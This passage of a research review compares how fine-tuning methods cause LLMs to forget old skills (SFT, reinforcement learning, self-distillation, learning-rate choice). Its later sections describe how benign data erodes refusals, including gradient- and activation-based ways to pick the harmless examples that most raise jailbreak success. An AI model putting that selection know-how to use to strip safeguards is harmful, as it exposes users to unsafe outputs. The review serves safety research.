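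They trained models with different learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples behind each weight update) and other settings, then compared the best old-skill score each method reached at each level of new-task accuracy. With reinforcement learning, old skills barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT they declined, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains in new-task accuracy came with large losses in old skills. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

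Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap with other models and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B. After SFT on Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points on the game but lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks. After GRPO, it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. In a separate test of open-ended conversation, a judge preferred the original model's answers over those of GPT-4 in 41.6% of cases. This rate fell to 0% after SFT on Countdown and was 42.0% after GRPO.

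### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best they found was the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over the new task's prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

They call this relationship an empirical forgetting law.

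Most of the evidence comes from ParityMNIST, a toy problem that could be run hundreds of times. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 6 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network was first trained on this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and then fine-tuned on the digits alone. One supervised fine-tuning (SFT) version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. The reinforcement learning version rewarded any answer of the right parity.

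When they plotted accuracy lost on clothing against KL divergence, the runs from all the methods fell along one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.96). In the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71. Other measures did worse in the toy experiment, including the size of the weight change (0.34), two measures of change in the network's activations (0.52 and 0.55), and the weight change scaled by Fisher information on the old task (0.58). This last measure is close to the quantity in Springer and colleagues' quadratic formula, but the formula covers only small changes, and many of these runs may have gone well beyond them.

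KL divergence could correlate with forgetting without causing it, because a harder training run might increase both. To test whether it is a cause, Shenfeld and colleagues changed the labels directly. For each image, they took the original network's probabilities, removed the digits of the wrong parity and rescaled the rest. Of all perfectly accurate labels, these "oracle" labels are the closest to the network's original predictions. SFT on them caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting.

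In this toy experiment, the SFT loss was harmless when the target answers were close to the network's own. Language models are harder to test this way because nobody can list every correct answer to an open-ended prompt and work out which mixture of them is closest to the model's own answers.

### Why the model's own answers might help

The theoretical argument for on-policy training begins with a simple procedure. Sample answers from the current model $\pi$, discard the wrong ones and train on what remains. If $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the surviving answers have the distribution

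$$q(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,R(y')}$$

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, $q$ has the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$. Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 to correct answer A, 0.1 to correct answer B and 0.6 to wrong answer C. Discarding C and rescaling the rest gives $q$, which has probability 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, and its divergence from the model is 0.92. A dataset that always gives answer B is just as correct, but its divergence is 2.30.

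Under certain conditions, repeating the procedure leads to the correct policy closest to the starting model. According to the paper, neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. The KL divergence minimised in the proof also runs in the opposite direction from the one in the forgetting law. This hardly matters in ParityMNIST, where that direction predicted forgetting almost as well (0.93), but no such comparison exists for the language models.

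Song Lai and colleagues also reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they explained it differently. Shenfeld and colleagues describe Lai's explanation as learning from negative examples, since reinforcement learning lowers the probability of wrong answers and SFT does not. Shenfeld's group tested this on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers retained old skills about as well as GRPO, while an off-policy method that used wrong answers gave results similar to SFT. Chen, Razin and colleagues instead describe Lai's explanation as a claim about the advantage estimator, the formula that turns rewards into a weight on each answer. They tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm without one, and it also caused little forgetting. But the model learned much less, gaining 7.5 points on Countdown with Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the retention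 may reflect smaller changes to the model.

A model can lose general skills even when it is trained on its own answers. In a variant named Self-SFT, Chen, Razin and colleagues sampled answers from the original model once, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. After training on MMLU this way, Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it trained on answers from the 70-billion-parameter model. Collecting new samples at the start of every epoch led to mild or no forgetting, with accuracy comparable to or higher than that of SFT. Updating the answers as the model changes therefore seems to reduce forgetting.

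These experiments also weaken the case for the forgetting law. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Squaring it gives 0.27, well below 0.71, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because one describes a straight line and the other a curve. Pooling the tasks may have hidden a closer relationship. For Llama-3.2-1B, Self-SFT had a divergence of 796.7 and a loss of 25.3 points on Countdown, compared with a divergence of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points on MMLU. Because divergence differed about twentyfold between these tasks, it is of little use for comparing forgetting across them. It could also rank runs wrongly within a task. On MMLU, the SFT run diverged further than Self-SFT but forgot less.

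*Retaining by Doing* also uses a simulation to explain why reinforcement learning retains more. The ideal model is represented as a curve with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT minimises the KL divergence from the ideal to the model, which penalises the model for missing anything in the ideal. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the other direction, which penalises the model for producing anything the ideal would not. If the model starts with a single peak, SFT forgets slightly less than reinforcement learning. If it starts with two, SFT takes probability from the old peak, while reinforcement learning moves the second peak towards the new task and leaves the old one mostly intact.

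The learning rates complicate this result. The simulated SFT run that learned the task and forgot used a rate of 0.15, while the reinforcement learning run used 0.01. At 0.01, SFT failed to learn the task in the 1,000 steps allowed. Because the two runs differed in both learning rate and whether the samples came from outside the model, the simulation doesn't show how much each contributed to the forgetting.

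### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many businesses have only a collection of good examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this situation. It uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the prompt $x$. The teacher sees the prompt and a worked example $c$, with an instruction to answer in its own way. Training moves the student towards the teacher on answers that the student samples:

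$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. The student still samples the answers, but in practice the training minimises the KL divergence at each token in the opposite direction, from teacher to student, because this worked better.

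The method depends on the teacher being accurate and staying close to the original model. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% after seeing the worked example. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents the teacher as a mixture of old and new behaviour, in proportions set by the example. On this account, a poorly chosen example could still lead the student to abandon old behaviour. When Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained a model on three tasks in turn, it retained each skill while learning the next with SDFT, but not with SFT.

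In SDFT, unlike SFT, the student writes the answers, and the target at each token is a full set of probabilities instead of one correct token. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) tests the second difference alone by applying the teacher's probabilities to the dataset's own answers. When trained on tool use, all four models learned more with this method than with SFT, but they scored only 0.04 to 0.81 points higher on old skills. So training towards a single correct token probably accounts for little of SFT's forgetting, at least on this task.

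Their results also show that a method can score well on retention because it fails to learn the new task, so a retention score means little without the new-task score. With Llama-3.1-8B, SDFT kept the average on old skills at exactly its original 65.98, but accuracy on tool use, the new task, fell from 52.57% to 35.05%.

### Gentler settings for ordinary SFT

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that researchers have been comparing these methods with badly tuned SFT. They reran the tool-use experiment from the SDFT paper on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and changed only SFT's learning rate and batch size.

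| Tool-use training | Learning rate, batch size | Tool use | IFEval | HumanEval | Average of six old skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.24 | 73.26 | 64.02 | 64.97 |
| SFT, aggressive | $5\times10^{-5}$, 64 | 67.35 | 40.05 | 47.36 | 54.26 |
| SFT, gentler | $1\times10^{-5}$, 16 | 66.32 | 69.86 | 61.18 | 63.54 |
| SDFT | $1\times10^{-5}$, 64 | 67.35 | 69.11 | 65.44 | 64.39 |

With gentler training, the model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but retained 9.27 points more of its old skills. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so the 1.03-point difference is one question on average across three runs.

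Both runs trained for two epochs on 4,046 examples, but the gentler run made about 506 weight updates with a batch size of 16, while the aggressive run made about 126 with a batch size of 64. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough measure of how far training can move the weights, which was 0.0051 for the gentler run and 0.0063 for the aggressive one. Because these totals are similar, the size of each step may matter more than the total distance. The linear models in the previous section can't explain this effect of the learning rate either.

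Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern when they reran four experiments from *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell below shows the change on the new task, then the average change on other tasks, both in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, high rate | SFT, lower rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
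| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

On MMLU, the high learning rate was worse on both counts for both models, so the loss of general skills brought no benefit. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting on both tasks in the smaller model.

The high-rate runs may not match the originals. The appendix to *Retaining by Doing* gives a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but Joshi and colleagues used $5\times10^{-5}$, the rate in the released code. The results suggest that the original runs used the code's rate. At that rate, Joshi and colleagues' runs lost 33.0 points on MMLU and 25.9 on IFEval, near the published 38.5 and 27.8. At $5\times10^{-6}$, with a smaller batch, their IFEval run lost only 1.6.

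Chen, Razin and colleagues had also tried cutting the learning rate, from $1\times10^{-4}$ to $1\times10^{-5}$. The model forgot less, but even after ten epochs it did not match the accuracy reached with the higher rate. That test used Self-SFT, and the model may have learned less from answers it could already produce than it would have from the demonstrations Joshi and colleagues used, though neither paper tests this.

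### Choosing settings for gain and retention together

To compare methods fairly, Joshi and colleagues score each combination of settings $\lambda$ by adding the change on the new task to the average change on old skills:

$$U(\lambda) = \big[\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\lambda) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{original})\big] + \big[\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{old}}(\lambda) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{old}}(\text{original})\big]$$

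They choose the settings with the highest $U$ on validation questions and report results on separate test questions, except on tool use, which had too few questions to split. In the first table, the aggressive SFT run gains 26.11 points and loses 10.71, for a score of 15.40. The gentler run gains 25.08 and loses 1.43, for a score of 23.65. They also try a second rule, which sets a limit on the loss of old skills and picks the settings with the largest gain within that limit.

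They applied the first rule to SFT and SDFT on chemistry, tool use and questions from the American bar exam, and measured losses on nine categories of old skills. On chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On tool use, both gained 28.5 and lost between 2 and 3. SDFT did better on the bar exam, where it gained 26.7 and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Under the second rule, with a loss of up to 3 points allowed, SDFT could gain 18.5 on the bar exam and SFT only 7.3.

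SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates and usually failed less badly when the rate was too high. A team that can do only a few trial runs might value this more than a point or two of accuracy, even though SDFT training took about 1.9 times as much computation. But SDFT could also cause severe forgetting: choosing its bar exam settings by new-task accuracy alone raised that accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered performance on old skills by 3.1 points.

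Joshi and colleagues have several successful gentle runs, and even one would disprove the claim that SFT on someone else's answers must cause severe forgetting. These runs don't show that on-policy data have no benefit, and the bar exam results suggest that such data do help when the new task is demanding. The runs don't refute the forgetting law either, because Joshi and colleagues did not measure KL divergence, and the gentler runs may have drifted less. They did track the size of the weight changes and the training loss, but neither distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones. Weight change was also a poor indicator in ParityMNIST.

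The conflict with *RL's Razor* is harder to resolve, because that study had already varied the learning rate, down to the same $1\times10^{-5}$. It found substantial forgetting at high accuracy on the same set of chemistry questions, with 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models as well as the smaller one. In both papers, the last few points of accuracy came with a large loss of old skills. When Joshi and colleagues selected only for chemistry accuracy, SFT gained another 2.2 points there and lost another 7.1 points on old skills. The rest of the disagreement could come from different demonstrations or benchmarks. Joshi and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on the chemistry questions, so it's unclear whether it would still beat well-tuned SFT there.

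At the highest learning rate, scores also fell more on tests that require a written answer, including instructions, code and mathematics, than on multiple-choice tests. The drops were about 20 to 49 points and 3 to 8 points respectively. A model may keep its knowledge but lose the ability to produce a usable answer, much as Ruscio and colleagues found in their classifiers. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same skills in both formats, which would help show whether a model has lost the knowledge or only the ability to answer in a particular format.

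Checking nine categories for every run takes a lot of compute, but scores on most old skills tended to fall together. Testing only MMLU, mathematics and harmful-prompt refusal led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine in every task the researchers tried with the 7-billion-parameter model. They also tried a search that starts with the smallest batch and lowers the learning rate whenever the loss of general skills exceeds 2 points. It needed four SFT runs per task instead of 21, and found the best settings for chemistry and tool use but not for the bar exam.

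### Jailbreak and refusal scores

Two of the nine categories concern safety. WildJailbreak contains prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and WildGuardTest checks how a model handles harmful requests. A judge model compares each answer with the behaviour specified in the dataset, and higher scores are better. The table shows the runs that Joshi and colleagues selected for balancing new and old skills, so the results should be close to the best case for each method.

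| Fine-tuning | Jailbreak, 7B | Harmful prompts, 7B | Jailbreak, 14B | Harmful prompts, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 77.2 | 32.8 | 79.8 |
| Chemistry, SFT | 18.0 | 75.1 | 24.9 | 77.9 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 13.4 | 73.0 | 19.0 | 75.5 |
| Tool use, SFT | 17.6 | 73.8 | 26.6 | 78.2 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 15.8 | 74.3 | 23.2 | 77.6 |
| Bar exam, SFT | 10.7 | 65.2 | 15.2 | 73.5 |
| Bar exam, SDFT | 11.8 | 70.9 | 16.7 | 74.8 |

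Every run lowered both scores, although none of the training tasks was about harmful requests. The score on plainly harmful prompts often fell only slightly, but the jailbreak score, already low, fell by half or more in the worst cases. SDFT, which samples from the model, did not consistently protect against this. Its jailbreak scores were lower than SFT's after training on chemistry and tool use, and slightly higher after the bar exam.

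The average of the nine categories hides much of this. After SFT on chemistry, the 14-billion-parameter model's average fell by only 1.3 points while its jailbreak score fell by 7.9, because a rise of 8.2 points in coding offset the loss. A developer could follow the joint rule and still release a model that is noticeably easier to jailbreak. The headline comparison of 1.03 and 9.27 points does not measure safety, because none of its six benchmarks covered jailbreaks or refusals.

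### When a smaller learning rate made results worse

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, report results that seem to contradict the advice to train gently. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought generated by another model, which include exploration, checking and backtracking before the answer. The table gives scores on a mathematics contest (AIME 2024) and on tests outside mathematics. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

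| Training | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | Coding | IFEval | Helpfulness on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 61.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 94.4 |
| $1\times10^{-5}$, 1 epoch | 28.7 | 58.6 | 34.4 | 40.5 | 61.6 |
| $1\times10^{-5}$, 2 epochs | 39.0 | 69.4 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 63.6 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$, 1 epoch | 44.3 | 69.3 | 42.2 | 54.3 | 79.3 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$, 8 epochs | 66.0 | 74.4 | 55.1 | 68.9 | 95.6 |

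After one epoch, the lower learning rate gave worse results on every test shown, most likely because training had barely begun. With a batch size of 256, an epoch is only 80 updates, compared with 506 in the gentler tool-use run at the same rate.

Performance in these experiments also dipped before it improved. At the higher learning rate, the average IFEval score over three runs fell from 64.2 to 35.6 after 20 updates, rose to 58.2 after 80 and ended at 68.4 after 640. A low rate would slow this process, so a short run could easily end before scores recovered. The two-epoch run partly supports this, since its coding and MMLU-Pro scores had passed the original model's. But its IFEval score had hardly moved, and Ren and colleagues do not report a long run at the lower rate, so we don't know whether that score would have recovered.

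The dip is probably due largely to the long reasoning traces. After 20 updates, the average response on IFEval had grown from 3,700 tokens to 28,300, near the limit of 32,768, so many responses must have reached the limit before giving an answer. The model seems to have learned to reason at length before it learned to finish. Later its responses grew shorter and its scores rose. Learning to write short tool calls involves no such intermediate stage, so there is less reason to expect a dip in the experiments of Joshi and colleagues.

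The starting models also differ. Ren and colleagues used pretrained models that had not been instruction-tuned, to study how new reasoning skills transfer to other subjects. Their final gains are mostly evidence of this transfer. The studies of forgetting started with finished assistants, which had more trained behaviour to lose. Training for eight epochs at $5\times10^{-5}$ could improve a base model's instruction-following but damage an assistant's.

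Aggressive training eventually did harm here too, as sixteen epochs at a constant learning rate of $1\times10^{-4}$ lowered scores broadly, including in mathematics. But with the number of updates fixed at 640 and a batch size of 32, eight passes through 2,560 examples gave better results on most tests than one pass through all 20,480. The contest score was 61.7 against 48.0, and the IFEval score was 63.4 against 59.8. So training for many epochs on a small dataset does not by itself do harm, at least when the answers are long and hard to learn.

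The content of the answers mattered even when the settings stayed the same. Ren and colleagues compared training on two sets of answers to the same mathematics problems. One set contained short solutions from a public dataset, some of which skip steps, and the other contained Qwen3-32B's final explanations without the chains of thought. Training on the public solutions lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's coding score from 37.5 to 20.4 and its IFEval score from 64.2 to 52.8. Training on Qwen3-32B's explanations instead raised the scores to 40.3 and 71.7. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the answers. Qwen3-32B's explanations may also be closer to what another Qwen model would write, which would favour the on-policy account. But InternLM2.5-20B, from a different family, showed the same pattern, so quality probably explains at least part of the difference.

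Countdown, the arithmetic game, could be useful training data when the answers included long chains of thought, although training on it had badly damaged Llama. Training on these longer answers raised the 14-billion-parameter model's contest score from 14.7 to 41.7 and its coding score from 37.5 to 43.8, with a small drop on IFEval. The topic was still narrow, but the answers demonstrated searching and checking, which are useful in other tasks. The benefit depended on the model. InternLM2.5-20B gained little in mathematics from the same data, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen gained little or nothing from the full mathematics set.

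Safety did not recover along with the other skills. Training on the long mathematical traces substantially raised the attack success rate in all three models tested, and removing the chains of thought made the increase much smaller. The 14-billion-parameter model often generated reasoning that justified complying, for example by describing a harmful request as "for educational purposes". An automated check found this kind of reasoning in 67.3% of its responses to harmful requests after training on the long traces, 31.0% after training on the same problems without them, and 6.3% before fine-tuning.

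## Experiments on harmless data and lost refusals

Ordinary training data can weaken a model's refusals, as can specialised data such as long chains of mathematical reasoning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by fine-tuning two chat models on general instructions of the sort many developers used at the time. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the data or the training settings cause the damage, and some now doubt that it is as large as the scores suggest.

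### General instruction data

Qi's group fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, about 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an older OpenAI model, and on Dolly, about 15,000 instructions and answers written by people. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images, after connecting it to an image encoder. Each run lasted one epoch. For Llama they followed the official recipe, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 128. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let them choose only the number of epochs.

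They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 rated each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers rated 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
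| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Llama partly lost its refusals after training on Alpaca, giving the most harmful kind of answer to 53 of the 330 requests (16%), up from one before. Deliberate attacks did much more damage. Five epochs on only ten openly harmful examples raised the rate to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 and 50.0% for Llama. The attack on Llama took five weight updates, compared with about 400 for one epoch of Alpaca.

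The damage was also uneven, with refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the most affected. Qi and colleagues suggest this could reflect gaps in the original alignment data. As for the overall decline, they suggest the model may forget its alignment, or training it to be helpful may work against its training to be harmless, but their experiments don't separate these two causes.

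Fine-tuning on Alpaca rewards the model for complying and hardly ever for refusing, and adding refusals to the data only partly offset this. Mixing in 250 safety examples lowered GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1%.

Raising Llama's learning rate to $5\times10^{-5}$ and using smaller batches generally increased the damage. Training for more epochs did not necessarily increase it, perhaps because an overfitted model becomes worse at answering any request, including a harmful one.

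### Which examples do the damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested whether some harmless examples are more damaging than others. They used keywords to remove openly harmful examples and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the remaining examples in two ways. One method, representation matching, ranks examples higher when their final internal activations are more similar to those of a few known harmful examples.

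The other ranking, gradient matching, estimates what a single training step on a harmless example $z$ would do to the loss on a harmful example $z'$. If $\ell$ is the loss, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\theta'$ the weights after the step, then for a small step

$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta),\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\big\rangle$$

When the product on the right is large and positive, learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more probable. He and colleagues calculated the gradients from the first ten tokens of each answer, where a model usually reveals whether it will refuse, and scaled them to equal length. Their final score was

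$$s(z)=\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

where $g(z)$ is the scaled gradient for $z$, $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient for ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average for the same requests with safe answers.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked examples for five epochs (25 updates) and tested it on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. The table gives average attack success rates over five runs, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-3.5 rated the answer 5 out of 5. The original model had a success rate of zero.

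| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 by representation matching | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 by gradient matching | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| Whole dataset, one epoch | 34.6 | 44.8 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the worst hundred in Alpaca did at least as much damage. The same selections also harmed Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, although He and colleagues chose them using the smaller Llama's activations and gradients.

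Subtracting the safe gradient was essential. When Alpaca was ranked by similarity to the harmful gradient alone, the bottom 100 examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% for the top 100. With the subtraction, the bottom 100 gave only 3.8%. Harmful and safe answers to the same request presumably have much in common, and the subtraction may remove what they share, leaving mainly the difference between complying and refusing.

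Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems, and the examples had little to do with crime or weapons. Random mathematics problems did more damage than random examples from the general datasets. Training on such examples may teach the model to start on a task immediately, even one it should refuse, but He and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found a damaging subset without using harmful examples. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by the model's activations and drew 100 examples at random from a cluster of list questions. By their measure, this set did 15.7% more damage than the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. They attribute this to the model overfitting to uniform data. Because they picked a cluster of list questions, the Alpaca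 result can't show whether the uniformity or the list format caused the extra damage.

Choosing the worst examples does not always make a difference. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, a hundred random examples did about as much damage as selected ones.

More recently, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, scored every example instead of looking only for the worst ones. They first trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on safety preferences. The weight changes gave them a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction, and they scored each harmless example by how much further its update pointed along the first than the second. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety one.

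While this drift grew from 0 to 6.0, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. This resembles the delayed collapse that Springer and colleagues' theory predicts, except that the theory has movement into the sensitive directions speeding up rather than slowing down. Harmless training might also move weights along the danger direction for a simpler reason. Wang and colleagues found that direction by SFT and the safety direction by preference training, so the danger direction's overlap with ordinary SFT may come partly from the shared training method.

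### Similarity to the alignment data

Hsiung and colleagues also studied whether refusals are less durable when the later fine-tuning data resemble the data used to train the model to refuse. Companies rarely publish their alignment data, so the researchers aligned their own models. They trained base versions of Llama-2 on general conversations mixed with up to 7,774 harmful prompts, each paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer. For each later task, they built versions using only the 1,000 or 5,000 alignment examples most similar to that task, the same number of the least similar, or a random selection.

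The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. A separate moderation model classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

| Alignment examples | 7B, Alpaca | 7B, SAMSum | 13B, Alpaca | 13B, SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 55.7 | 49.7 | 85.0 |
| 1,000 most similar | 48.3 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 85.7 |
| 1,000 random | 56.3 | 48.7 | 59.3 | 80.0 |
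| 1,000 least similar | 45.3 | 47.7 | 50.3 | 77.0 |
| 5,000 most similar | 44.7 | 39.0 | 52.8 | 80.3 |
| 5,000 random | 41.3 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 76.3 |
| 5,000 least similar | 39.7 | 35.7 | 48.7 | 70.0 |
| All 7,774 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 38.0 | 53.3 |

In every column, models aligned on the least similar examples were safer than those aligned on the same number of the most similar ones. The largest gap is 10.3 percentage points, for the 13-billion-parameter model on SAMSum. Part of that gap probably existed before the later fine-tuning. Averaged over the four tasks in the study, the 13-billion-parameter models aligned on the 5,000 most similar examples began with 16.7% unsafe answers, compared with 10.3% for those aligned on the least similar.

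The relationship is also less regular than Hsiung and colleagues suggest. Random selections did worst in three of the eight comparisons, but they should fall between the most and least similar ones if similarity is the main factor. When the later data were openly harmful, the 7-billion-parameter model aligned on the 5,000 least similar examples did slightly worse than the one aligned on the 5,000 most similar (69.7% against 67.0%).

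Comparing the last two rows is more useful to a developer. The full set contains the 5,000 least similar examples plus the 2,774 most similar ones, and adding the most similar ones lowered the share of unsafe answers by 6 to 17 points. Similar alignment data therefore still helped, at least when added to the rest. A developer limited to a fixed amount of alignment data might prefer examples unlike the expected fine-tuning task, but these results are no reason to discard similar ones.

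Hsiung and colleagues recommend that companies keep their alignment data private, so that attackers can't imitate it, and that fine-tuning services choose the model whose alignment data is least similar to the customer's data. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) report evidence against the second recommendation in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, Alpaca and samples of Orca, and compared each dataset with a public collection of safety examples. Orca was the most similar to the safety examples but did almost no harm. Attack success rates were 16.0% after Dolly, 18.5% after Alpaca, and 0.0% or 0.2% after Orca, depending on the size of the sample.

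This conflict may not matter much. The similarity scores were 0.002, 0.005 and 0.013 on a scale where 1 means an exact match, so none of the datasets resembled the safety collection. Kim's group also used a public collection, not the data Meta used to align Llama. The Orca result does show that training on tens of thousands of general instructions does not always weaken refusals. Orca's answers came from newer and more capable OpenAI models than Alpaca's, which may have helped, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the answers.

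### Looking for warning signs in a dataset

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) looked for simple features of a dataset, such as the length or tone of its answers, that could predict the damage from fine-tuning on it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six datasets: Alpaca as the general benign set, three covering engineering, law and cybersecurity, and two that were openly harmful. They stopped every run at the same training loss so that differences in how well the model had fitted the data would not distort the comparison. Then they attacked the models with three automated methods that search for wording that defeats refusals.

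The original model's average attack success rate was 18.8%. It rose to 20.0% after training on engineering data, 20.4% after Alpaca, and 21.7% after law or cybersecurity data. The harmful datasets raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

The legal and cybersecurity models showed only tiny increases in vulnerability, although Pandey's group describe them as more vulnerable. The largest increase on any single attack was 5 points. The published percentages are consistent with 80 test prompts per attack, which would make that increase four prompts. The more natural reading is that fine-tuning on harmless data reduced this model's robustness very little.

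A more basic weakness in the search for warning signs is that the two harmful datasets did nearly all the damage, so any feature that distinguishes them from the other four will correlate with attack success, whether or not it has any effect. Their answers were longer, more toxic and more repetitive than those in the other datasets, which could explain why attack success rose with answer length and with the toxicity of both prompts and answers, and fell with the variety of words in the answers. The reported significance levels also correspond to 18 independent observations (three attacks on each of six models), although each feature has only six different values.

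Pandey and colleagues also estimate causal effects, concluding for example that toxic prompts do harm by changing the model's internal representations. Six datasets are too few to support such conclusions. A better test would change one feature at a time, such as by pairing the same questions with long and short answers.

### Gentler training and weight averaging

Kim's group argue that poor training settings, more than harmless data itself, cause much of the reported loss of safety. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each weight update for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B, adding epochs where slower settings would otherwise have left the task only partly learned. For Llama-2 trained on Dolly, better settings cut the attack success rate on the 520 AdvBench requests from 15.96% (83 unsafe answers) to 4.62% (24). Scores were similar on MT-Bench,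 a test of how well a model answers general questions.

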